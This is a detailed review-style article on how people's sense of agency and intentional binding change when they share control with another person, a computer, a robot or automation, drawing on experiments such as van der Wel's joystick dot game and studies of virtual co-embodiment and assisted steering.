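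In 2019, Ouriel Grynszpan and co-workers ran an experiment closer to a shared steering wheel, physically coupling two people through one control device. In some trials they replaced one person with a robot but led participants to believe that they were still paired with a person. The robot could start a movement or follow one, and it gave way when the participant pushed back hard enough. A tone sounded between 700 and 1,300 milliseconds after the action. Binding was weaker with the robot than with a person, although most participants could not consciously tell the difference. Grynszpan and co-workers proposed that people unconsciously pick up physical cues in how a human partner moves.

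*Sense of agency in joint action* (Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work, and the pattern it reports looks very consistent. Replacing a human partner with a computer or robot led to a loss of binding for both the partner's contribution and the participant's own. With the coupled robot, binding was not entirely lost, since it still exceeded that in a baseline without any action.

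These experiments also share a confound. A person who carries out someone else's orders shows weaker binding for their own actions too. Computers and simple robots tend not to adjust to the person they work with, so they may put people in the role of a follower. A human partner who didn't adjust might then have much the same effect, and the difference would have little to do with machines as such.

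### A computer that pulled the hand

In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Felix Woolford and Keisuke Suzuki (2026) compared working alone, with a computer and with a person, keeping the physical movements as similar as possible. They recruited 23 pairs of students. Each student held a motorised arm and used it to move a cursor on a screen and press one of two virtual buttons. A tone followed 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later, and the student estimated the delay.

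When two people worked together, the cursor sat halfway between their positions:

$$p_{\text{cursor}} = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}$$

The motors pulled each hand towards the cursor, and pulled harder the further apart the hands were. If one student headed for the left button and the other for the right, both felt the disagreement at once.

The computer partner yielded much less to the participant. It chose a button at random at the start of each trial, kept that choice throughout, and set its own position so that the shared cursor went straight to the button. For example, if the cursor needed to be at 10 and the participant's hand was at 4, the computer moved to 16 so that the two positions averaged 10. The participant therefore had only a little influence on the cursor's path and felt the arm pull their hand through the button press.

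Participants noticed this. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated their agency at 2.57 on average when alone and at −2.24 with the computer. With a human partner the average was 0.24, but this conceals a split, because some people felt clearly in control and others clearly not. The time estimates looked quite different:

| Actual delay | Mean estimate alone | With the computer | With a person |
|---|---|---|---|
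| 300 ms | 314 ms | 341 ms | 387 ms |
| 500 ms | 489 ms | 491 ms | 507 ms |
| 700 ms | 682 ms | 632 ms | 661 ms |

Averaged over the three delays, the estimates were about 495 milliseconds alone, 488 with the computer and 518 with a person. These averages did not differ reliably, so the type of partner had no main effect on binding. If binding tracked the feeling of control, the estimates with the computer should have been clearly the longest. The estimates did become less precise with either kind of partner, as people overestimated the short delay and underestimated the long one. They might do this if they were less sure when the button had gone down.

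Within the human pairs, binding was related to agency. The 22 participants who said they had pressed the button intentionally gave shorter estimates, relative to their own estimates when alone, than the 19 who said they had not, a large difference of 0.82 standard deviations. In 17 of 22 pairs, one partner started the movement more often than chance would predict, and these leaders generally reported more agency and showed stronger binding than their followers.

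Woolford and Suzuki found no such relation with the computer, but their experiment was unlikely to detect one because all but two participants reported low agency with it, leaving too few who felt in control for a comparison. They also compared the estimates that the two groups from the human condition gave in the computer condition, and found no significant difference. This makes it unlikely that the low-agency group simply gave longer estimates regardless of partner. It doesn't establish that binding and agency are unrelated with machines in general, and a computer that sometimes let the person lead would provide a better test.

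The design also can't show that binding with the computer was strong, only how it compared with binding in the other conditions. Before almost every block, participants practised alone and learned the true delay after each practice trial, so their estimates when alone were close to correct. Without a passive baseline, it isn't clear how much binding there was in any condition.

### A partner called Bobby

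Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, tested what happens when a machine partner might or might not act. Participants in two online experiments watched a circle grow and pressed the space bar to stop it. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if the circle turned red before it was stopped. They worked alone in some blocks and in others had a virtual partner called Bobby, shown as a smiling face on the screen, that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a program that acted on 30 per cent of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80 per cent of its full size.

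After the participant pressed the bar, there was a delay before a tone sounded and the circle changed colour. The participant then held the bar down to reproduce the length of that delay. Le and colleagues divided the reproduced time by the true time, so a lower ratio indicates stronger binding. They analysed only trials on which the participant had acted, so the press was equally effective at stopping the circle with or without Bobby.

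In the first experiment, with 123 people in the analysis, rated control fell from 69 out of 100 alone to 63 with Bobby. The time ratio also fell, from 0.98 to 0.91, meaning that binding became stronger. In the second experiment, with 102 people, ratings fell from 72 to 62 and the ratio from 0.89 to 0.84.

The second experiment also included blocks in which Bobby watched but could not act. Ratings in these blocks were about the same as when participants worked alone, so Bobby's ability to step in lowered the ratings. Le and colleagues also attribute the change in binding to this ability, but the evidence is weaker. The binding ratio with Bobby watching was 0.87, which did not differ reliably from the ratio in either of the other conditions. The evidence that Bobby strengthened binding at all is also modest, with Bayes factors of about 2 to 3. A Bayes factor of 3 means the data are three times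 as likely if there is an effect as if there is none.

Le and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the split. Someone working alone has to stop the circle, while someone working with Bobby can leave it to him, so pressing the bar is more of a choice. Earlier work had linked having a choice to stronger binding. The lower ratings resemble the diffusion of responsibility found in groups of people, where each person feels less responsible because somebody else could act.

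It is unclear whether any of this is specific to machines, because the experiments had no human partner for comparison. In earlier work by Francesca Ciardo and co-workers that did include one, people tapped a cube to stop a balloon from bursting. They reported less control when a physical robot could also stop it, and the reduction was about the same with a human partner. A mechanical pump did not lower their ratings. On this measure, people treated the robot much as they treated a person, whereas the time estimates in the studies by Obhi and Hall, Sahaï and Grynszpan had suggested a sharp difference.

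### Does "I" dissolve into "we"?

Obhi and Hall's idea of a joint identity is part of a wider dispute about what people feel when they act together. Loehr (2022), in *The sense of agency in joint action*, describes two possibilities that Pacherie proposed. Two people carrying a couch may have a sense of shared agency, in which each feels that control is divided between them. Singers in a large choir may instead feel that they are acting as one, and the boundary between self and partner blurs. Pacherie called this second feeling we-agency, and Loehr calls it united agency.

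We-agency is a stronger idea than the we-mode, in which a person judges a joint action from the group's standpoint. A rower can rate the crew's control this way and still be well aware of pulling their own oar. In we-agency, at least in its purest form, people lose that awareness of their own part.

Le Besnerais and colleagues argue that researchers should drop the concept until someone finds evidence for it. Binding for a partner's action isn't such evidence, they say, because it would look the same if a person felt agency separately for themselves and for the partner. They also reconsider interviews with members of a string quartet, who described being absorbed in the music and carried in directions nobody had planned. Other researchers had interpreted this as a shift from "I" to "we". Le Besnerais and colleagues think it sounds more like a loss of agency altogether, and they note that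 those researchers described the music as having a "will" to which the players must submit.

Their most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which people made the same movements in synchrony, which ought to encourage partners to merge their senses of agency. Participants felt that they and their partner influenced each other. If a shared sense of agency were replacing their individual one, their ratings of their own agency should have fallen, but they did not.

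Supporters of a collective sense of agency can point to work by John Dewey and co-workers, in which two people tracked a moving target with one joystick each. One joystick could move the tracker only to the left and the other only to the right. People felt most in control when both joysticks worked, including the one they weren't holding. This suggests that they judged control partly by what the pair could do. But they were rating their own control, so it is hard to interpret the result as a loss of the sense of an individual self.

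The results for human pairs in Woolford and Suzuki's experiment also fit badly with the idea that partners merge into a single agent. Merged partners should feel similar agency over the same button press, but the leader and the follower did not.

The case for dropping we-agency therefore looks good, but the "sense of joint agencies" that Le Besnerais and colleagues propose in its place is less well supported. They hold that people keep one sense of agency for themselves and another for their partner, and that the two are linked. Their main evidence is that binding disappeared for a person's own action, as well as for the machine's, when the partner was a machine. Yet binding did not fall with Woolford and Suzuki's computer, and it rose with Bobby.

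### If binding reflects prediction

All of this assumes that binding is related to intention, which a growing number of researchers doubt. Marc Buehner argued in 2012 that binding stems from causation, and that people perceive two events as closer together when they think one caused the other. In 2019, Suzuki and co-workers found that people showed binding when they only watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a button. A 2024 paper by Kong and co-workers reported no evidence for a form of binding specific to intention. Others have published contrary results, and Le and colleagues defend the measure for voluntary actions, as long as the conditions being compared have the same causal structure.

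If the doubters are right, the results of the machine studies mostly reflect timing. Grynszpan's robot sometimes led and sometimes gave way, which would have made it hard to anticipate when the joint action would be complete. Woolford and Suzuki's computer always led, along a smooth and regular path, so participants could tell when the button would go down even though they had almost no control over the movement. Woolford and Suzuki suggest that this is why binding fell with the robot but not with their computer. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the two experiments differed in other ways, but it would be easy to test by making a human partner erratic and a machine partner regular and seeing which one weakens binding.

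Obhi and Hall's result with the computer behind the curtain is harder to explain this way, because the participant made the same tap and heard the same tone after the same delay, whoever the partner was supposed to be. Either beliefs about a partner can change how people perceive the link between cause and effect, or the result needs to be replicated before other research relies much on it.

People's ratings of their control don't depend on what binding measures. They reported little control when a computer dragged their hand to a button, and somewhat less than usual when Bobby could step in. But ratings can be odd too. In Le and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated their control over a circle they could only watch at 32 out of 100 on average.

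For shared control, the more worrying possibility is that a person could lose control without any change in binding. Woolford and Suzuki warn that a system could produce strong binding just by behaving consistently, even if the person has no real control. By that reasoning, a driver whose car steers itself smoothly to the middle of the lane might show as much binding as one who does all the steering.

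## What happens to the feeling of control when two partners want different things?

To study how conflicting intentions affect the feeling of control, an experimenter needs to know what each partner wanted before either moved. Van der Wel's video game experiment, in which all the partners were people, is central here because it recorded these intentions on every trial.

Forty-eight pairs of students moved a red dot from the centre of a screen to one of two circular targets. One student's joystick moved the dot only left and right, and the other's moved it only up and down, so neither could reach a target alone and it was always clear who had caused each movement. Both could see the whole screen, but a divider hid them from each other and white noise in their headphones kept them from communicating.

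Before each trial, each student privately typed the number of the target they meant to go to. They then moved the dot as quickly as they could. Afterwards, each student rated how much in control they had felt and how well they thought they had performed, both on a scale from 1 to 10. Neither saw the other's answers.

The targets appeared in two of four possible corners, which made six layouts, and each pair did 12 trials with each layout, or 72 in all. In four of the layouts, one student decided which target the pair reached. When the targets were at the top left and top right, for example, the vertical student had to push up either way, and the horizontal student chose between them. Van der Wel calls these students the follower and the decider. In the other two layouts, the targets were diagonally opposite, and neither student could decide alone.

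### One trial on paper

Each target's centre was 250 pixels to one side of the starting point and 250 pixels above or below it. Take the starting point as (0, 0) and put the targets at the top left, (−250, 250), and the bottom right, (250, −250). The horizontal student has typed the top-left target and the vertical student the bottom-right one. The first pushes left and the second pushes down, so the dot heads for

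$$(-250, -250)$$

which is the bottom-left corner, where there is no target.

One of them now has to reverse. If the horizontal student gives way and pushes right, the dot ends up at the bottom right and the vertical student wins. If the vertical student gives way, the dot ends up at the top left. If both give way at once, the dot heads for the empty corner at the top right and they have to start again.

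Both joysticks work fully on every trial. The loser's joystick still moves the dot along its own axis, and the dot finally reaches a target because the loser reverses direction. So if losers report less control, it can't be because their joystick had less effect on the dot.

### When the layout fixed the roles

Van der Wel analysed the ratings with a statistical model that accounted for differences in how long the trials took. Its coefficients, written *b*, can be read as points on the ten-point scale.

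On trials with a decider and a follower, students judged their control to be lower when the two had typed different targets (b = 0.57). Deciders' and followers' judgments did not differ reliably (b = 0.22). Van der Wel interprets this as a sign that the students judged control as a group (the we-mode), because followers who judged only by their own contribution (the I-mode) should feel less in control than deciders.

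This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the standard error of the role effect was 0.28. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a difference of about 0.3 points in one direction to about 0.8 in the other. A difference of 0.8 would be larger than the effect of wanting different targets. Other researchers have found role effects. Loehr reviews an experiment by Solène Le Bars and co-workers in which leading increased people's own sense of control, and *Turning on the we-mode*, a systematic review, cites several studies in which the person who started a joint action felt more agency than the one who followed.

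The deciders' results are also odd, because a decider always reached the target they had typed and couldn't know that the follower preferred the other one. The drop of 0.57 should therefore have appeared only among followers, but it didn't differ reliably between the roles. Van der Wel counts this similarity as further support for the we-mode, but a decider who takes the group's standpoint still can't know what the follower secretly typed. Deciders seem unlikely to have sensed the disagreement from disappointed followers pushing hesitantly, because the results stayed the same when van der Wel allowed for how jerky both students' movements were. More likely, the experiment was too imprecise to detect the difference between the roles.

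Van der Wel notes that a follower's choice was closer to a preference than to a conflicting intention, since people can't rationally intend an outcome they know they can't control.

### When the partners had to settle it themselves

The effects were larger on the diagonal layouts, where the students' intentions could genuinely conflict. The table compares these effects with those from the trials with fixed roles.

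| Comparison | Lower judged control (b) | Lower judged performance (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles: different targets typed, against the same target | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Lost the conflict, against both wanting the same target | 1.49 | 0.99 |
| Lost the conflict, against won it | 1.65 | 0.76 |
| Lost the conflict, against a follower with an unmet preference | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Won the conflict, against both wanting the same target | No reliable difference | 0.33 |

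The loser and the disappointed follower both ended up at a target they had not chosen, but the loser reported 0.71 points less control than the follower. Missing the preferred target can therefore account for only part of the drop. The coefficients for the unmet preference (0.57) and for having to give way (0.71) sum to about 1.3, close to the full drop of 1.49, although they come from separate analyses and need not add up.

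Winners felt as much in control as students who had agreed from the start, but thought the performance was worse. Van der Wel suggests this could make even winners less willing to keep working with their partners, and recommends settling roles in advance when one partner will lead.

Van der Wel tested whether losing reduced the feeling of control less in pairs where one student nearly always gave way, as if by tacit agreement. The measure was the more dominant student's share of wins, which ranged from half to all. The other student's ratings of control rose only slightly with this share (a correlation of 0.15), and not reliably.

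The experiment couldn't assign winning and losing at random, because whoever reversed became the loser. A student who already felt unsure of what was happening may have been quicker to reverse, so some of the gap between winners and losers could have existed before anyone reversed.

Later accounts sometimes conflate the two situations. Wen and colleagues, who apply the result to driving automation, write that conflicting intentions left the "decider" with a high sense of agency and the "follower" with a low one. But van der Wel uses those terms for roles fixed by the layout, and in that situation role made no reliable difference to the sense of agency.

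### From "we" to "I"?

Van der Wel also compared the ratings with the movements. A student's smoothness on a trial was one divided by the number of peaks in the speed of their movement:

$$s = \frac{1}{n_{\text{peaks}}}$$

An uninterrupted push has one peak and scores 1, while one that stops and restarts three times has four peaks and scores 0.25. In the I-mode, people should feel more in control when their own movement is smooth, regardless of how smoothly their partner moves. In the we-mode, their partner's smoothness should matter too.

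On the diagonal layouts, judged control correlated with smoothness as follows:

| | Own smoothness | Partner's smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Both wanted the same target | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Won the conflict | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Lost the conflict | 0.22 | −0.08 |

Only the last figure, −0.08, did not differ reliably from zero. Van der Wel concluded that people normally judge their control in the we-mode, and that being overruled pushes them into the I-mode, where they no longer draw on their partner's movements. With fixed roles, ratings generally tracked both students' smoothness, except among followers who got the target they wanted. Their ratings tracked neither student's smoothness and may have depended mostly on the outcome.

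All these correlations are small. Even 0.28 corresponds to only about 8 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Van der Wel calculated a correlation for each student with at least three trials of the relevant kind. The degrees of freedom imply that only about 50 of the 96 students had enough trials to be included in the comparison across all three outcomes.

The losers still noticed their partner. Their ratings of *performance* rose with the partner's smoothness (correlation 0.40). So if they moved into the I-mode, they did so for one question but not for the performance question, which they answered a few seconds later.

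A partner's smoothness may also mean something different in a lost conflict. A smooth partner is a good one when both students want the same target, but when they disagree, the smoothest partner is the one who pushes steadily towards their own. This ends the trial sooner, which people like, but leaves the loser no chance of getting their way. The two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero without any change in how the loser judges control.

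The more recent paper *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions* suggests that people take a partner's task into account even without meaning to. In its experiments, two people jointly controlled a cursor, and each had a narrow or a wide target to reach. The researchers pushed the cursor sideways and measured the corrections that players made before voluntary control could begin. A narrow target requires a stronger correction than a wide one, and the players' corrections reflected their partner's target as well as their own. The losers in van der Wel's game may have kept representing their partner's task in this way after they stopped feeling that control was shared.

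### Could something simpler explain it?

The argument for a shift between modes is partly circular, because the main evidence that losers are in the I-mode is the same pattern in their ratings that the I-mode is supposed to explain. Other explanations of this pattern don't involve modes.

One possible explanation is prediction error, which, in the comparator model, weakens the feeling of control. The loser's stick moved the dot as it should, so there was no error in the movement itself. The dot went to the wrong target, but this also happened to followers who wanted the other target, and van der Wel argues that a theory based on whether the result matches the intention should predict the same drop in control for both. This argument isn't decisive, because followers could see from the layout that they had no say and so had little reason to expect their preferred target, whereas the loser set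 off expecting to reach theirs.

Pacherie (2013) explains in *How does it feel to act together?* that people acting together have to predict each other's actions and the combined result, as well as the effects of their own actions, and that their sense of agency depends on how accurate this joint prediction is. When their intentions conflict, the prediction fails almost immediately, as the dot drifts towards an empty corner. It fails for both partners, yet the winners reported no loss of control. A theory of this kind can fit the results only if the final outcome affects the sense of agency much more than the detour does.

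*Game theory and partner representation in joint action* offers a more formal version, in which the sense of agency combines prior beliefs about an action's goal and constraints with the likelihood of the predicted movement outcomes. Such a model might reproduce the difference between losers and followers from their prior beliefs alone. Fitting one to van der Wel's data would be a good test of whether the modes explain anything more.

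Having to change one's mind could also weaken the feeling of control. Sahaï and colleagues describe an experiment by Nura Sidarus and Patrick Haggard in which people pressed a left key for the letter S and a right key for H, and each press made a colour appear. When the letters around the target called for the opposite key, people responded more slowly and felt less control over the colour. They had no partner and lost nothing, but they had to overcome a pull towards the wrong action. A student who gives way in the dot game also has to drop one action and choose its opposite, while the winner can keep pushing. This explanation fits the difference between winners and losers rather well.

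Wasted effort may also reduce the feeling of control when partners want different things, though there is little direct evidence for this. In an earlier experiment that Loehr reviews, van der Wel and co-workers had pairs swing a pole between two endpoints by pulling on cords at its ends. How much control they felt was not related to the pair's average force or to how they divided it. However, those partners wanted the same thing, and pulling hard may feel different when the effort is wasted.

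Losing may also affect the feeling of control, because people's ratings of control are sensitive to how well things turn out. *Metacognition of agency across the lifespan (2016)* reports a computer game in which the experimenters artificially improved people's performance. Children aged 8 to 10 took full credit for the improvement. Adults' ratings can be swayed too, including by other people's opinions. In *Susceptibility of agency judgments to social influence* (2022), Baptista, Jacquet and colleagues had 35 adults catch falling X's with a cursor and rate their control from 1 to 7. Participants then saw a computer-generated rating of their control, supposedly from another player who had watched them, and could revise their own. They tended to move towards the other rating. In the dot game, a partner who refuses to give way may also signal to the loser who is in charge.

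Pagliari and colleagues note that people also tend to feel less responsible for a group's decisions when these turn out badly, so the losers may have been distancing themselves from a trial that went badly. A bad mood alone should have lowered both of their ratings about equally, but their rating of control fell further than their rating of performance (1.49 points against 0.99). Among winners, only the rating of performance fell. Losing may still affect felt control in particular, because being overruled shows people rather directly that they are not in charge.

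The experiment lacked a condition that could separate these explanations. In such a condition, a student would set off for one target, and an unexplained fault in the game, with no partner involved, would force them to settle for the other. If judged control also fell by about 1.5 points there, the drop would not be specific to conflict with a person. If it fell by much less, the partner would matter, and a change of mode would be a more plausible explanation.

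### One question with two meanings

Van der Wel asked students how far they had "felt in control", without specifying whether this meant each student alone or the pair. Pacherie had pointed out the general problem that someone who has acted with a partner and says "yes" to a question about agency might mean "I did it" or "we did it". In the dot game, students could have answered for the pair when all went well and for themselves when it didn't. This would be a sort of shift from "we" to "I" in how they understood the question, but not necessarily in how they experienced the action.

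Le Bars and co-workers asked people separately about their own control and the pair's control. In their experiment, which Loehr describes, partners moved a cursor to one of four targets. Some targets carried rewards, so the partners might want different ones. When their goals could diverge, people felt less strongly that the pair was in control. Their sense of their own control depended more on whether they were leading and on how much random noise the experimenters added to the key presses. Le Bars, Bourgeois-Gironde and colleagues ran a later experiment with 50 pairs, reported in *Motor Coordination and Strategic Cooperation in Joint Action*, and again found that people's sense of their own agency depended particularly on motor cues.

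These results are probably the best support for the idea that conflicting goals damage the "we", but they don't show that the "I" grows stronger to replace it. *How does it really feel to act together?* criticises Pacherie's account for assuming that people must give up one kind of agency to gain the other. Without that assumption, an overruled partner could lose both kinds, which may be what happened to van der Wel's losers, who rated their control low.

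Believing that a partner wants something else doesn't seem to reduce a person's sense of control. Loehr also reviews an EEG study in which Cho and co-workers told people they would sometimes cooperate with a partner and sometimes compete to move a cursor to different targets. On the critical trials, both partners had the same target, yet people reported less control when they believed they were cooperating than when they believed they were competing. This agrees with van der Wel's result, where the winners felt fully in control despite open conflict, so when conflict does reduce the feeling of control, the cause seems to be having to give way.

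### Partners who push on the same thing

A partner can reduce a person's feeling of control even when both want the same outcome. Dewey, Pacherie and Knoblich (2014) found this in *The phenomenology of controlling a moving object with another person*, in which partners tracked a moving target together, each using a joystick.

In one version, the partners' roles overlapped because both joysticks moved the cursor left and right. Two pushes in the same direction doubled the movement, and opposite pushes cancelled out. People felt most in control when only their own joystick moved the cursor. Even appearing to share control lowered their ratings. They seem to have treated the partner's contribution as a disturbance, much as a driver might treat a motor that turns the same steering wheel.

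In the complementary version, with one joystick for left and one for right, people instead felt most in control when both worked.

Van der Wel accepts the broad finding but has two objections to counting it as evidence for the we-mode. First, pairs tracked the target better in some conditions than in others, and people felt more in control when they tracked it better. Dewey and colleagues did not correct for this, so the higher ratings might only reflect better tracking. Second, complementary joysticks make the task closer to taking turns, since only one is useful at any moment, whereas both students had to push at once in van der Wel's own game.

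Loehr reports that a pair's performance correlated only weakly with felt control, and explained little once the analysis allowed for how closely the dot followed the person's own joystick. This weakens the first objection. But a second active joystick always makes the dot follow one's own less closely, which should lower the ratings. In the complementary version they rose, so something about the partner's help must have outweighed that loss. Better tracking is still the obvious candidate, and Dewey and colleagues themselves list group performance among the influences on felt control.

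If roles matter this much, van der Wel's result may depend on each student controlling a separate axis. Nobody in the dot game felt a partner push against their stick. Two people with conflicting goals and overlapping controls would have to deal with both the conflict and the physical interference.

### Two people in one avatar

Virtual reality allows experimenters to set exactly how much control each partner has. Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual Co-Embodiment*, had 12 pairs of men share a single virtual body, which each saw from the first-person perspective as if it were his own. The avatar's right hand was at the weighted average of the two men's real hands:

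$$p_{\text{avatar}} = w\,p_1 + (1 - w)\,p_2$$

The weight *w* varied from trial to trial among 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. At 25 per cent, the first man has a quarter of the control and the second has three quarters.

The task was to touch one of four spheres. In the free version each man chose a sphere for himself. In the target version one sphere lit up for both of them, and in the trajectory version they also had to follow a marked path to it. After each trial, both rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt in control. Felt control rose steadily with actual control in all three versions, but the men felt more control over the same share when they had a common target. The straight lines that Fribourg and colleagues fitted to the ratings give these values:

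| Actual control | Free choice | Common target | Common target and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |

According to these lines, a participant who had no control over the hand but shared a target with his partner felt about as much in control as one who had 24 per cent of the control and chose his target freely. One participant wrote that when a trial went especially well, he wondered whether he had moved the arm himself.

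A common goal might produce the feeling of control directly, because the hand does what the person intends. It would also produce it indirectly, because two people who reach for the same sphere move in much the same way, so the avatar's hand stays close to where each feels his own hand to be, even if he isn't controlling it. Fribourg and colleagues found that the distance between the avatar's hand and the person's own was larger in the free version at every level of shared control, and that it had a very strong negative correlation with felt control (about −0.84). Their design can't separate the two explanations, and van der Wel's can do so only in part. His students saw a dot instead of a hand, so no virtual hand could drift away from their own, but losing a conflict still meant a detour on the screen.

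Some of the men noticed the conflict. One wrote, "I felt in competition especially for the free task." The free task also took longer when the men shared control than when one had all of it, as one would expect if they sometimes headed for different spheres. But nobody recorded which sphere each man had in mind, so the ratings for the free task combine cases where the men agreed with cases where they disagreed. Separating these cases might well have shown a larger effect of disagreement.

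In *ShareYourReality*, Puttur Venkatraj, Meijer and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with 20 pairs, giving each partner 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the control. People again felt more agency with a shared target than with a free choice, and their hands moved more in step. The pairs always did the two tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have contributed. In half the conditions, both partners also felt a vibration when their hands overlapped in virtual space. This was meant to help them coordinate, but it lowered their sense of agency when they had a free choice.

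Seeing a partner's goal may be more useful than feeling where they are. Hapuarachchi (2022), in *Knowing the intention behind limb movements of a partner increases embodiment*, divided an avatar differently, giving one person its left arm and the other its right. The partners had the same goal, different goals that both could see, or different goals that they couldn't see. According to Toyohashi University of Technology's *Virtual co-embodiment of a joint body with left and right limbs* (2022), people felt significantly more agency over the partner's arm when they had the visual information they needed to predict its movements. But co-author Michiteru Kitazaki, quoted there, said that this sense of agency was weak and that people's physiological responses did not differ significantly between the conditions. Even when the partners' goals differed, they didn't conflict, because each partner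 controlled a separate arm.

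## When does automation lower the feeling of control, and when does it raise it?

When two people steered one dot, the one who had to give way felt less in control. Experiments with machines rarely reproduce this conflict. Researchers have mostly varied how much of a task the machine does while giving it the same goal as the person. Even so, in some experiments people felt less in control as the machine did more, and in others they felt more in control.

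### An autopilot that took over one step at a time

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had 13 people supervise a simulated aircraft. None had particular expertise in flying. Whenever another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the display marked it with a red circle. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. The researchers automated these steps one by one:

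| Level | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | System | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | System | System | Person |
| Full automation | System | System | System |

After a further 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated this delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. After each block of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

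Each time the system took over another step, the ratings fell and the time estimates grew. Longer estimates indicate weaker intentional binding, which Berberian and colleagues interpret as a gradual loss of agency.

The estimates are more surprising than the ratings. At the first three levels, participants pressed the same button and judged a delay that began with that press, yet the delay seemed longer when the system had chosen the heading beforehand, and longer still when it had also set it. The ratings are less informative because people who had done less of the work could just report that fact. The two measures had an average correlation of −0.84 within each participant, but each correlation rests on only four points, and any two measures that change steadily from level to level will correlate strongly. The level of automation had no reliable effect on the estimates at 750 milliseconds,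 though that is already a long delay by the standards of binding research.

*Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) found a similar pattern in an online experiment with 180 people and no aircraft. A tone followed a key press after 1,250 to 2,250 milliseconds, and participants reproduced the delay by pressing the space bar twice. One group pressed the key whenever they liked, and their reproductions were 29 milliseconds too short on average. A second group pressed it after an alert from the computer, and theirs were 31 milliseconds too long. For the third group, the computer triggered the tone, and the error grew to 84 milliseconds. Since the first two groups both pressed the key themselves, the prompt alone seems to have weakened binding.

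The prompted group was also the only one affected by a memory task. Their reproductions were 2 milliseconds too long when they had to remember two letters and 61 milliseconds too long when they had to remember eight. Zanatto and colleagues suggest that the two tasks competed for the same mental resources. These results are all time estimates, though, so they are evidence about the feeling of control only if binding measures agency.

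### Assisted steering and a robot arm

In a 2018 driving-simulator experiment by Yun and co-workers, described in a 2019 review by Wen and colleagues, the assistance steered only when the car was leaving the road. Drivers still reported a lower sense of agency on a questionnaire than when they drove manually. Wen and colleagues think this was probably because drivers could easily detect the interventions. Presumably nobody wanted to leave the road, so the driver and the assistance had the same overall goal, but their steering conflicted at that moment.

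Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, varied the amount of help more finely. Their 24 participants used a joystick to bring a robot arm's gripper to an object on a table. The software already had the object's position, so it never had to guess where the person wanted to go. It computed the straight line to the object and blended that direction with the person's:

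$$a_{\text{output}} = \alpha \, a_{\text{robot}} + (1 - \alpha) \, a_{\text{user}}$$

At α = 0, the person steers the arm alone. At α = 1, the arm heads for the object whichever way the person pushes the joystick, but they still control its speed, and it moves only while they use the joystick.

In one part of the experiment, participants set α with a dial. In another part, the dial was off and the researchers set α to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without revealing the value. Participants then said how far they agreed with four statements about control, such as that they had caused the movement they saw. Felt control fell on all four as α rose.

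The gripper's path also became shorter and more direct with more help. Across all the trials, people tended to feel more in control when the path was longer (a correlation of 0.52), which Collier and colleagues describe as a possible trade-off between the feeling of control and performance. But α affected both path length and the feeling of control. More help shortened the path and also took the steering away from the person, so the correlation doesn't show that doing well makes people feel less in control.

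Their most useful idea may be the disagreement angle, which measures how far the arm's movement departs from the person's command:

$$\theta_d = \operatorname{arctan2}\left(|a_{\text{output}} \times a_{\text{user}}|,\; a_{\text{output}} \cdot a_{\text{user}}\right)$$

Suppose the person pushes straight ahead while the object is directly to the right, and the two commands are equally strong. The arm moves 18 degrees to the right of the person's push when α is 0.25, and 72 degrees to the right when α is 0.75. But if the person pushes straight towards the object, the angle is zero whatever α is, so even a large share of automation produces no disagreement.

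In the experiment, the larger angles mostly occurred on trials where participants rated their feeling of control below the midpoint of the scale. Collier and colleagues propose that a robot could monitor the angle while it works, since it can't keep stopping to ask for a rating. They think the angle captures only the immediate feeling of a mismatch, not the judgment people reach after considering everything they know about the task.

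The dial results are harder to interpret. In 54 per cent of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or close to 0.5, where the dial started, and in two thirds of trials participants never changed the setting. They may have been happy with it or too busy with the joystick. Still, although participants felt most in control without help, the average setting was at zero in only about 5 per cent of trials and around full automation in about 20 per cent.

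In *Swarm UIs*, Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues (2026) found the same decline with interfaces made of many small moving modules. They compared nine levels of assistance in three experiments. More assistance reduced the sense of agency, and task difficulty did not change this effect. The modules' predictability mattered only for the techniques that gave the least assistance.

### Help that raised the feeling of control

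Difficulty mattered a good deal in the dot game whose program ignored people's mistaken commands. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had 17 students steer a moving dot into a square with two keys, each of which turned the dot by 10 degrees. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, if the dot was already heading within 90 degrees of the square's direction, the program ignored any command that would turn it away. After each trial, students rated how much they had controlled the dot, from 1 to 9.

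At delays of 400 and 700 milliseconds, students finished faster and felt more in control with the help. At 100 milliseconds, the help made no reliable difference to either. The program discarded about half of their commands at the longest delay and almost a third at the shortest, so even at the shortest delay students lost a lot of influence over the dot without feeling less in control. Only one student noticed that many commands had no effect while the dot headed for the square.

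Wen and colleagues explain this by how reliable each source of information is. People can easily compare what they pressed with what the dot did when the delay is short, but not when it is long, so with long delays they rely more on whether the dot is getting to the square. In their statistical model, help raised felt control only by improving performance, which fits this account. But performance can't explain everything, because students did at least as well with help at a 400-millisecond delay as without it at 100 milliseconds, yet felt less in control.

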